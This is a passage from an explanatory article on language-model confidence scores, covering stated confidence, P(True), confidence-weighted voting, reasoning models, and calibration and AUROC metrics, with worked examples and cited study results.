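# Verbalised confidence, P(True) and confidence-weighted voting: do a language model's own scores tell right answers from wrong ones, and do they still work on reasoning models?

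## Confidence scores, repeated sampling and reasoning models

A confidence score is a number attached to a language model's answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. A user can ask the model to write the number itself, or a program can ask the model whether the answer is correct and read the probability it gives to the word "True". People use these scores to decide when to rely on an answer and to choose among several answers the model gave to the same question. Much of the early evidence for both uses comes from models that reason briefly or not at all before answering. Newer models reason at length first, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers began to test whether the scores still work on them.

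### Next-token probabilities and sampling

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the formula as

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

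where $K$ is the number of tokens and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with raw scores of 2 and 1. At $T=1$ they get probabilities of 73% and 27%. At $T=0.5$ the split is 88 to 12, and at $T=2$ it is 62 to 38, so a low temperature favours the leading token and a high one evens things out.

The software then draws the next token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Every later probability depends on the text so far, so one different draw early on can change the whole answer. This is the main reason the same question yields different answers on different runs. Many set-ups also shorten the list of candidate tokens before drawing. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes top-k sampling as keeping only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together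 exceed a chosen total.

Runs at a temperature of zero often differ, even though the software always takes the most probable token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, trace the differences to rounding. A processor stores numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which in turn depends on what else the processor is handling. A paper from the company Thinking Machines, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), attributes the differences mostly to server load, because a busy server groups requests into batches of varying size. Fu and colleagues measured token probabilities in four small models, one of them a reasoning model. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. P(True) is also a token probability, so it should behave the same way, and a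 score of 0.6 may shift a little on a repeat while a score of 0.99 should hardly move.

### Chain-of-thought and majority voting

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write one by putting a few worked examples into the prompt. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. With worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Writing the steps before the answer seems to improve accuracy. When Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots instead, or put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy stayed at about the level of the ordinary prompt.

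Sampling and chain-of-thought together give many different routes through one problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed to sample several of these routes, ignore the reasoning, and return the final answer that turns up most often. For $m$ samples with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ the rule is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

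where the term in the sum is 1 if sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The method goes by the name self-consistency, or plain majority voting, although the winner needs only more votes than any rival and not more than half.

Suppose five samples on the cafeteria question end in 9, 27, 9, 49 and 3. The correct answer, 9, wins with two votes, even though three of the five samples are wrong, because the wrong answers are all different. If all three wrong samples ended in 27 instead, the model would still be right in two of five samples, but the vote would return 27.

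Majority voting depends on how a model's errors are distributed. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning agree on their final answer more than incorrect ones do, and voting worked well on the models of 2022. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, notes that the right answer can still win the vote when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are diverse. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, taking more samples makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

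### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

An instruction-tuned model is a text-predicting model that developers have trained further to follow requests. It will write a chain of thought if prompted to, typically a few hundred tokens long. A reasoning model has gone through another kind of training, usually reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and adjusts it to get more reward.

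DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an unusually bare version of this, a model called R1-Zero. For each training question the model wrote 16 outputs, and a program gave each output $i$ a reward $r_i$. The training algorithm then compared each output with its group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

and made outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for the right format, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer after it. It set no conditions on how the model should reason. Nor did it contain anything for a good estimate of the model's own chances of being right, which is worth remembering when one later asks the model for such an estimate.

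During training, the traces (the reasoning text before the answer) grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens and came to include checks of earlier steps and attempts at alternative solutions. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% for single answers. Majority voting raised it further to 86.7%, so voting can still help a model that reasons at length. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages, including training on example responses and rewards for helpfulness, but it also writes out its reasoning before answering.

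Reasoning models are hard to compare with other models because any two models tend to differ in size, training data and other ways. Some models can run with or without reasoning on the same weights (learned parameters), so a researcher can change the reasoning while keeping the weights fixed. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes training the largest Qwen3 models first to reason and then on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The smaller models learned both modes from the larger models' outputs. A flag in the user's message switches between the modes. With reasoning off, the model leaves the space for the reasoning trace empty and goes straight to its response, which may still contain some working. Later Qwen models kept the switch, and *Beyond Correctness* (2026) includes tests of models from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.7 with reasoning on and off.

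### Four sources of a score and two jobs for it

A confidence score can come from four places:

- A stated number: the model writes out how likely its answer is to be correct, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100.
- P(True): the probability the model gives to "True" (or "Yes", or "1") when a prompt asks whether a particular answer is correct.
- The probability of the generated text: an average over the probabilities of the tokens in the reasoning and the answer.
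- Agreement among samples: the share of sampled answers that match the one in question.

A stated confidence score and agreement between repeated samples require only the model's text. P(True) and the probability of the text require access to token probabilities, which not every service provides.

A confidence score, whatever its source, has two different uses. One is to decide which questions' answers to trust. A system that has answered a thousand questions can withhold the answers with low scores (abstaining), send those questions to a stronger model (routing), or give them to a person. For this use, scores must be comparable across questions.

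The other use of confidence scores is to choose among several answers to one question. In the unlucky version of the cafeteria vote, two samples give the correct answer, 9, and three give 27. Suppose the samples that give 9 have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and the others have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding up the scores instead of counting votes gives 9 a total of 1.7 against 0.7 for 27, so the correct answer wins even though fewer samples gave it.

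A confidence score can be good at separating right answers from wrong ones across different questions without helping to choose between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, show this with a thought experiment in which a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Every answer to an easy question is scored 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. These scores are perfectly calibrated, because 95% of the answers scored 0.95 are right, as are 5% of those scored 0.05. They also work well across questions. If there are equally many answers to easy and hard questions, a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one 95% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. But all the answers to any one question have the same score, so weighting the vote by score doesn't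 change the result, and on a hard question the vote usually picks a wrong answer.

The example is extreme, but the mechanism is common. A score can reflect the difficulty of the question (an obscure topic, say, or a long calculation) and hardly respond to the particular answer. Wang and colleagues found something similar in 2022 when they weighted votes by the probability of the generated text. On GSM8K the weighted vote scored 74.1% and the plain vote 74.4%, because the length-adjusted probabilities of the different samples were nearly the same. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the best-calibrated of their own scores helped voting least. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for reasoning models. A vote only compares samples from the same problem, so a test that pools answers from all problems mixes the ability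 to tell right answers from wrong ones within a problem with the ability to tell which problems are hard.

The converse is not true either. A score might rank the answers to each question correctly but still be higher on hard questions than on easy ones. It would then be useful for weighting votes but not for deciding when a person should step in.

### Why results may not carry over to reasoning models

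Taubenfeld and colleagues call their method of weighting votes Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, or CISC. They tested it on nine instruction-tuned models, none of them reasoning models, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, ranging from 2 billion to 123 billion parameters. CISC beat plain majority voting in nearly every combination of model and dataset.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that we can't assume such findings transfer to reasoning models. A reasoning model may consider and discard several candidate answers within a single trace, so one sample can already show some of the doubt that would otherwise appear only across many samples. This could improve the model's confidence scores, because the discarded answers are in the text when it rates its final answer. It could also make the scores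 worse, because the wrong answers that remain have often passed the model's own checks, and the model may well accept them again when asked for a score. Which effect is larger has to be measured, and the result may differ by subject because, as Del and colleagues point out, the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models has concentrated on mathematics.

Direct evidence suggests that reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers more likely to agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning on and off and estimated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. In the cafeteria example, this probability is 0 when the wrong answers are 27, 49 and 3, and 1 when all three are 27. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems,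 it was 0.38 with reasoning off and 0.51 with reasoning on. It rose in all ten pairings of model and benchmark. Several of the individual differences are statistically uncertain, so the evidence lies mainly in the consistency of the increase.

Reasoning also reduces the number of wrong answers, which limits the damage to overall accuracy. But when a reasoning model is wrong, its samples are more likely to give the same wrong answer. Confidence scores can then correct the vote only if they give the minority of right answers enough extra weight to outvote the identical wrong ones.

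## How to get a stated score or a True/False probability

Stated scores and P(True) both usually start from a question and a finished answer. Small changes to the prompt, or to how a program reads the reply, can change the scores substantially. Reasoning models add another difficulty because their replies begin with a reasoning trace rather than a verdict.

### Asking the model to write a score

The basic procedure has four steps:

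1. Put the question to the model and store the whole reply.
2. Extract the final answer from the reply.
3. Send a new prompt with the question and the answer, and ask for a score on a fixed scale.
4. Convert the reply to a number between 0 and 1 and store it with the answer.

The prompt in step 3 can be short:

> Question: {question}
> Proposed answer: {answer}
> How likely is it that the proposed answer is correct? Reply with a whole number from 0 to 100 and nothing else.

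The program fills in the curly brackets, and a reply of "85" becomes 0.85.

The usual scale is 0 to 100, but the user can also ask for a plain 0 or 1, which is easy to parse but loses a lot of information. A model will normally write "1" whether it gives "1" a probability of 0.55 or 0.98, so many answers end up tied. If the program can read the probability of "1", it should use that as the score instead, which makes the method the same as P(True).

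A third option is to have the model choose from a list of phrases. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range. They turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into a four-option test and put 1,000 questions to each of four models. Each model first chose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability of that option's token. In a separate pass, the model saw the question, the options and its own choice, and picked one of the ten phrases.

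The phrases separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing. Their AUROC (the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing) was between 0.53 and 0.60. The token probabilities, after a rescaling step fitted on other questions, reached 0.63 to 0.75. They did better than the phrases in all four models, and the gap was widest for GPT-4o, at 0.75 against 0.55. The other models were Gemma 3 27B, the chat version of DeepSeek-V3 and an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 80 billion parameters, and none of the four is a reasoning model.

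The token probability here is that of the chosen option (1, 2, 3 or 4), not that of a "Yes" in a later judgment, so this result does not count in favour of P(True). This probability exists only for multiple-choice questions or very short answers. The result does show that a model's written self-assessment can miss information that its output probabilities contain.

However, stated scores contain some information that those probabilities lack. The correlation between the two was only 0.32 to 0.43. When Kumaran and colleagues later gave the models the option of not answering, both measures helped to predict which questions each model would decline, and using both predicted this better than using either alone. So a stated score seems to reflect something that affects the model's behaviour, even when it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

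### Before or after solving

A user can ask the model for a score before it tries the question. This takes little compute and suits a system that must decide whether to look something up or pass the question to a stronger model. But the score can't help with voting, because every sampled answer would get the same weight.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) compared the scores that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave before and after solving a question. Kale first showed the model only the question and asked for its chance of solving it, from 0 to 100%, but told it not to solve it yet. In a second prompt, the model solved the question with a chain of thought. In a third, Kale showed it the question and its answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct, but told it not to solve the question again. The test used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions and 400 logic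 puzzles.

| Model | Questions | AUROC before solving | AUROC after solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.05 to 0.09 on either side, so most of these differences could be noise. Claude's gain on mathematics is too large to be noise. Its scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing when it gave them before solving the problem, and fairly well when it gave them afterwards.

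Claude's confidence scores on logic questions got worse instead. The drop in AUROC is within the margin of error, but the increase in the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.34 to 0.47, is harder to dismiss. Kale suggests that writing out a long argument can sometimes create false certainty. If so, that is a concern for reasoning models, which write much longer arguments.

Both models can reason at length, but the paper doesn't state which reasoning setting it used. It left most other settings at their defaults and capped replies at 450 tokens, which leaves little room for a long reasoning trace. The results are therefore probably closer to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting than to a reasoning model at full effort.

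Asking for confidence after the model answers doesn't eliminate overconfidence. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by type of error, and when the model had made up facts, its mean confidence was 84% before solving and 76% afterwards. Kale also had native Marathi speakers write 201 questions about local events in India. On these questions, the confidence scores given after solving had an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for Claude. Translating the standard questions into Marathi had made little difference to calibration, so the language alone doesn't seem to be the problem, although the local questions differ from the translated ones in more than their subject.

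### In the same reply or a second one

The model can also write the score in the same reply as the answer, which saves a call. The prompt then ends with an instruction such as "Give your answer, then your confidence from 0 to 100". However, this extra instruction can change the answer itself, and the user has to generate all the answers again to try a different scale. If the score comes from a second call, the answers stay fixed and the user can score them in several ways.

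Asking for the score in a separate call may also give better scores. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, tested four small open-weight models on 1,000 trivia questions. One prompt asked for ten guesses and a probability for each in a single reply. Another showed the model one answer and asked for a percentage. The separate question had the higher AUROC in three of the four models, for example 0.79 against 0.60 for Qwen3-8B. In Gemma-3-4B it had the lower AUROC, 0.73 against 0.79. The single-reply prompt also asked for nine extra guesses, so these results are at most weak evidence that the separate call itself helps.

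The second call can continue the same conversation, where the model has its working in context and can detect a weak step, or start a new one, where the user can choose to show it the working or just the final answer. CISC, the weighted voting method, uses a follow-up prompt after the finished answer. If several samples compete in a vote, the program should score each in its own conversation, because otherwise the score for one may depend on the others.

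### Reading P(True)

For P(True), the judging prompt allows only two replies:

> Question: {question}
> Proposed answer: {answer}
> Is the proposed answer correct? Reply with only "Yes" or "No".

The program asks the software for the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. It finds the entries for "Yes" and "No", turns them back into probabilities and divides:

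$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{No}}}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{Yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{No}}$ are the two log-probabilities. Suppose they are −0.22 and −1.77. Then $e^{-0.22} = 0.803$ and $e^{-1.77} = 0.170$. The two add up to 0.973, and the score is 0.803 / 0.973 = 0.825.

The missing 0.027 belongs to other tokens. Some of these may be other spellings of the same answer, such as "yes" or "Yes" with a space in front, which many models treat as separate tokens. The program should add their probabilities to the total for yes or no before dividing. If "yes" has a log-probability of −4.0, which is a probability of 0.018, the total for yes becomes 0.821 and the score rises to 0.828. The correction is small here, but it can be large for a model that gives a high probability to an unexpected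 spelling.

Dividing by the sum of the two probabilities can also hide a failure. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 0.002 and "No" 0.001, and the other 0.997 goes to a token like "The" or "Let". The formula returns 0.67, which looks like a mild yes, although the model was about to write something else. It's worth storing the sum with each score and discarding scores where the sum is low.

The wording of the judging prompt determines what the score measures. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, asked whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", with the letter A for yes and B for no. A correct but unhelpful answer might get a low score on that prompt, so a test of correctness is safer if it asks only about correctness. The model may also favour the letter A whatever it stands for, which the user can check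 by swapping the letters on a few hundred answers.

### Where the two methods came from

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had Anthropic's models answer questions and then judge their own answers as true or false. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, mathematics word problems and short programs. The judgments improved when the model saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them, presumably because it could see what else the answer might have been.

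Stated scores have a separate origin. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to write a level of confidence along with its answers to arithmetic questions. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues showed that prompting could be enough. They found that the probabilities written by models tuned on human feedback were better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

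Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence, and that their scores fall mostly between 80% and 100%. Researchers have found the same in later studies.

The results of Tian and colleagues conflict less than they seem to with those of Kumaran and colleagues, who found token probabilities superior, because the two papers emphasise different properties. Before any rescaling, the stated scores in the SimpleQA test were closer to the true accuracy than the raw token probabilities in three of the four models. The token probabilities were too high, but they ranked right answers above wrong ones more often. A user with a set of labelled questions can correct scores that are uniformly too high. When Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the stated scores in this way, the average gap between confidence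 and accuracy fell from 0.16–0.27 to 0.03 or less, but the AUROC stayed as poor as before.

Researchers now often ask the model to reply "Yes" or "No", or with one of two letters, instead of "True" or "False", and they run the prompts on smaller models that anyone can download. They also no longer assume that showing the model other sampled answers helps. Kapikiran and colleagues tested this with five models on three sets of questions, with four sampled answers per question. Showing the other answers raised the AUROC in seven of the fifteen cases and lowered it in eight. The comparison is imperfect because the program kept the highest-scoring answer each time, and the extra context could change which one that was. Even so, the benefit that Kadavath and colleagues found doesn't look reliable.

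### Stated scores against P(True), and small models

Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared P(True) with stated scores on the same answers to trivia questions. P(True) had the higher AUROC in three of four models: 0.82 against 0.79 for Qwen3-8B, 0.72 against 0.70 for Qwen3-1.7B, and 0.83 against 0.77 for Llama-3.2-3B. The stated score had the higher AUROC for Gemma-3-4B, at 0.73 against 0.70.

The order changed again when the models wrote short biographies and the program scored each factual claim separately. For Qwen3-8B, the stated score reached 0.75 and P(True) only 0.63, while for Gemma-3-4B, P(True) was slightly ahead. Neither method is reliably better, so it makes sense to try both on a sample of one's own questions. The Qwen3 models can run with reasoning, but these prompts asked for a short phrase as the answer and a single word or number as the verdict, which fits reasoning being off.

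Kapikiran and colleagues argue that a model doesn't have to be large for P(True) to work. In their simplest test, they generated one answer per question at temperature zero and collected one judgment of each answer. The questions came from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (academic subjects) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams).

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
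| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

These are AUROC values for P(True). On the medical questions, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral model answered only 20% correctly, against 42% for GPT-4.1, but its P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as GPT-4.1's did. This supports the main claim. However, the paper's conclusion that reliability stays stable across model sizes is based on the best of nine scoring methods for each model and dataset, chosen on the same questions used to evaluate it. This makes every model look better than it would with a method fixed in advance.

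It also hides the row for GPT-OSS-120B, where P(True) was no better than chance. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, and the paper doesn't give its reasoning setting (or that of Qwen3.5-9B, which can also reason). The model may normally begin its reply with a reasoning trace, in which case the first token is not a verdict and the probabilities of A and B at that position mean very little. But this can't fully explain the result, because GPT-OSS reached 0.57 to 0.65 when the same judging prompt was used on four sampled answers and the highest score was kept. P(True) from a reasoning model needs to be checked before anyone relies on it.

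The correctness labels have a weakness too. GPT-OSS-120B also served as the judge that compared every answer with the reference, including its own answers.

### High scores for answers that can't all be right

A model that judges one answer at a time doesn't have to be consistent across answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give an example in which Qwen3-8B was asked what Carla keeps in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. The reference answer is a machine gun. The model answered "A gun" and gave it a P(True) of 1.00, but in separate prompts it also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs, 0.99 to a jar of pickles and 0.92 to a set of keys. It did reject some candidates, giving 0.12 to a jar of honey and 0.01 to a pair of binoculars.

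Stated scores have the same fault. In one example, the question was how many years a certain official served as Mufti of Tunisia, and the right answer was 3. GPT-4.1 scored each whole number from 1 to 10 as a possible answer, in separate prompts, and stated 100% confidence for eight of them and 80% for the other two.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose suggestibility as the explanation, meaning that a model that knows little about a topic is more willing to accept a claim just because the claim appears in the prompt. To test this, they had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, then added up the P(True) scores for each question, giving near-duplicates only partial weight. If the answers are mutually exclusive, a consistent model's scores should total no more than 1. The totals were often above 1 and were higher on average for questions the model got wrong, as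 the hypothesis predicts.

Their remedy is to divide by the total. If $f(c_0)$ is the score of the model's answer and $f(c)$ that of an alternative $c$, the corrected score is

$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w(c)\, f(c)\right)}$$

where the weight $w(c)$ shrinks towards 0 for alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. In the cello example the total is 5.91, so the score of the gun falls from 1.00 to 0.17. For Qwen3-8B on the trivia questions, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.85. Averaging the result with the agreement among sampled answers raised it to 0.88.

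This correction helps with deciding which questions' answers to trust, but much less with choosing among answers to one question. Dividing the scores of all the answers to a question by the same total doesn't change their order or the winner of a weighted vote, and answers with equal scores, such as a gun, a bomb and a stash of drugs, would still tie.

Scores are more useful on some other questions. Kapikiran and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4.1 scored four sampled answers to the question of which US state produces the most peaches. Three of the answers were California, which matches the reference answer, and they got 0.98 or 0.99. The fourth was Georgia, a popular misconception, and it got 0.42. The scores for the two incompatible answers still add up to more than 1, but here they would help a vote. The difference may be that the model has some information about peaches and almost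 none about Carla's cello case. If this holds generally, scores help least when the model has little information about the question, which is also when a vote most needs help.

### Faults to check for

**Bunched scores.** Scores can be too similar to use, even when they are high for good reason. In the trivia test, Qwen3-8B gave both answers exactly the same P(True) in about a third of all pairs. The top score went to 24% of the wrong answers, so even the strictest possible cut-off let those through. Asking for a finer scale doesn't necessarily help, since a model can still give many answers the same score, such as 95 out of 100.

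With P(True), some ties come from rounding. Differences of 8 and 12 between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" give scores of 0.9997 and 0.999994, which both round to 1.00 at two decimal places. Storing the difference instead preserves the order. This helps with ranking but not with weighted voting, because weights of 0.9997 and 0.999994 are practically equal. Scoring fifty answers before a large run takes a few minutes and shows how widely the scores are spread.

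**Some replies don't parse.** A model may write a sentence instead of a number, or refuse. On a scale of 0 to 100, it may also write "0.9", or "1", which could mean one per cent or complete certainty. Wang and Stengel-Eskin got no output from Gemini-2.5-Flash on 86 of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and excluded those questions from all their experiments. In tests by Kumaran and colleagues, DeepSeek's chat model wrote long replies despite being told to give only a number, so they raised its limit to 5,000 tokens, compared with 3 for the other models.

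A program should accept only scores in the agreed format. If a reply doesn't match, the program should try again once or twice and then record the score as missing. Filling the gap with 0 or 50 creates a score the model never gave. The share of missing scores also matters, because failures may be more common on hard questions, and leaving those out would make the remaining scores look better than they are.

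P(True) requires token log-probabilities, which are always available from a model the user runs on their own machine. Through a provider's interface, whether they are available depends on the provider and sometimes on the settings. Wang and Stengel-Eskin note that many GPT and Gemini models return the probabilities of the top few tokens. Kumaran and colleagues could not get log-probabilities from DeepSeek's model at temperature zero through their hosting service, so they sampled at 0.7. Kale relied on stated scores because the tests covered closed models available only through an interface. Access can differ between two models from the same company and change with an update, so it is safer to test the exact model and reasoning setting with a request before building anything on P(True).

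A list of top tokens may also leave out one of the two words. If "Yes" has a log-probability of −0.001 and the last token on the list has −9, then "No" has a probability of at most $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001, and the score is above 0.999. If both words are missing, there is no score, and the program should not fill one in.

When log-probabilities aren't available, the user can ask for the verdict many times and count the replies. At temperature 1, with top-k and top-p truncation turned off, the share of "Yes" replies estimates the probability that the log-probabilities would give. The estimate is rough. If 17 of 20 replies are "Yes", it is 0.85 with a standard error of about 0.08, and it takes twenty calls instead of one.

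### Judging with a reasoning model

With a reasoning model, the user has to decide whether the model judges its answer right after solving the question or reasons again first. None of the four recent studies compares the two, so the user has to choose based on how each option works.

To get a verdict without new reasoning, the program keeps the original trace in the conversation, adds the judging prompt and stops the model from writing another trace. On models with a reasoning switch, such as Qwen3, it can turn reasoning off for this one reply. The first token of the reply is then the verdict, so the P(True) formula applies unchanged. This takes almost no compute beyond processing the existing text. The model can also use any doubts written in the original trace, though it may simply accept its own conclusion again.

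Some chat software removes earlier reasoning traces from a conversation without telling the user. The model then judges the answer alone, or the answer with a short summary, while the user believes the full reasoning is included. The only safe check is to inspect the exact text that goes into the model.

If the model reasons again before giving its verdict, it can redo the calculation or try another method, and it may catch an error that it missed before. But the program must then read the verdict after the new trace, not at the start of the reply. By that point the trace has usually reached a conclusion ("so the answer is wrong"), and the probability of "Yes" will be close to 0 or 1. This probability mostly reflects how the trace ended and is a poor measure of how likely another trace was to end differently.

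To get a graded score back, the program can sample several judging traces and average. If $t$ stands for a judging trace,

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sum_t P(t)\, P(\text{Yes} \mid t) \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} P(\text{Yes} \mid t_j)$$

for $m$ sampled traces. Suppose five traces end with P(True) readings of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02, 0.99 and 0.97. The average is 0.79, which is a reasonable score for an answer that survives four checks out of five. A program that took only one reading would have recorded near certainty, or, with bad luck, 0.02.

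Judging each of eight sampled answers with five traces takes 40 traces on top of the original eight. For a fair comparison, the method should be compared with a plain majority vote over 48 answers, assuming that a judging trace is about as long as a solving trace.

The user can ask for the answer and a confidence score together, so that the model writes both at the end of a single trace. The model can then consider how likely it is to be right while it is still reasoning, and no second call is needed. However, the request for a score is present while the model solves the question, so the user should check that accuracy doesn't drop. The user should also collect scores the same way for every answer in a comparison, because a score given straight after solving and one given after a second round of reasoning are not on the same scale.

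## How to test whether the scores separate right from wrong answers

To test a score, the user needs questions with known answers and several sampled answers to each. Every sampled answer has a score $p_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Several measures each combine the scores and labels into a single number, and the same scores can look excellent on one measure and useless on another.

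A thought experiment from Taubenfeld and colleagues shows how far the measures can disagree. A model answers one easy question and one hard question twenty times each. On the easy question, 19 answers are right and all twenty have a score of 0.95. On the hard question, one answer is right and all twenty have a score of 0.05.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether scores match the frequency of right answers. The user sorts the $N$ answers into bins by score, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of right answers:

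$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their mean score. In the example, score and frequency agree in both bins, so the ECE is 0.

ECE does not measure whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right half the time and gives every answer a score of 0.5 has an ECE of 0. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses the same bins for every method it compares.

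The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and label, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

On the easy question, each right answer contributes $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and the wrong one contributes $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, for an average of 0.0475. The hard question gives the same average. A constant score of 0.5 would give 0.25, so the Brier score reflects the information in the example's scores. It is also strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected value. But it combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and it doesn't show whether the discrimination is between questions or between answers to the same question.

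### AUROC over all answers

Pooled AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, whichever questions they belong to:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-)$$

where $p^+$ is the score of a random right answer and $p^-$ that of a random wrong one. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUROC ignores calibration entirely. Halving every score would leave it unchanged.

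The example has 20 right and 20 wrong answers, which makes 400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 361 pairs, the scores tie in 38, and the right answer has the lower score in one. Each tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is (361 + 19) / 400 = 0.95.

All 361 wins come from comparing a right answer to the easy question with a wrong answer to the hard one. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, make this visible by writing pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

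$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{same}}$ is the number of right-wrong pairs from the same question, and $A_{\text{same}}$ is the share of them in which the right answer scores higher, with ties counting half. $N_{\text{diff}}$ and $A_{\text{diff}}$ are the same quantities for pairs from different questions. In the example, $A_{\text{same}}$ is 0.5 over 38 pairs and $A_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.997 over 362 pairs.

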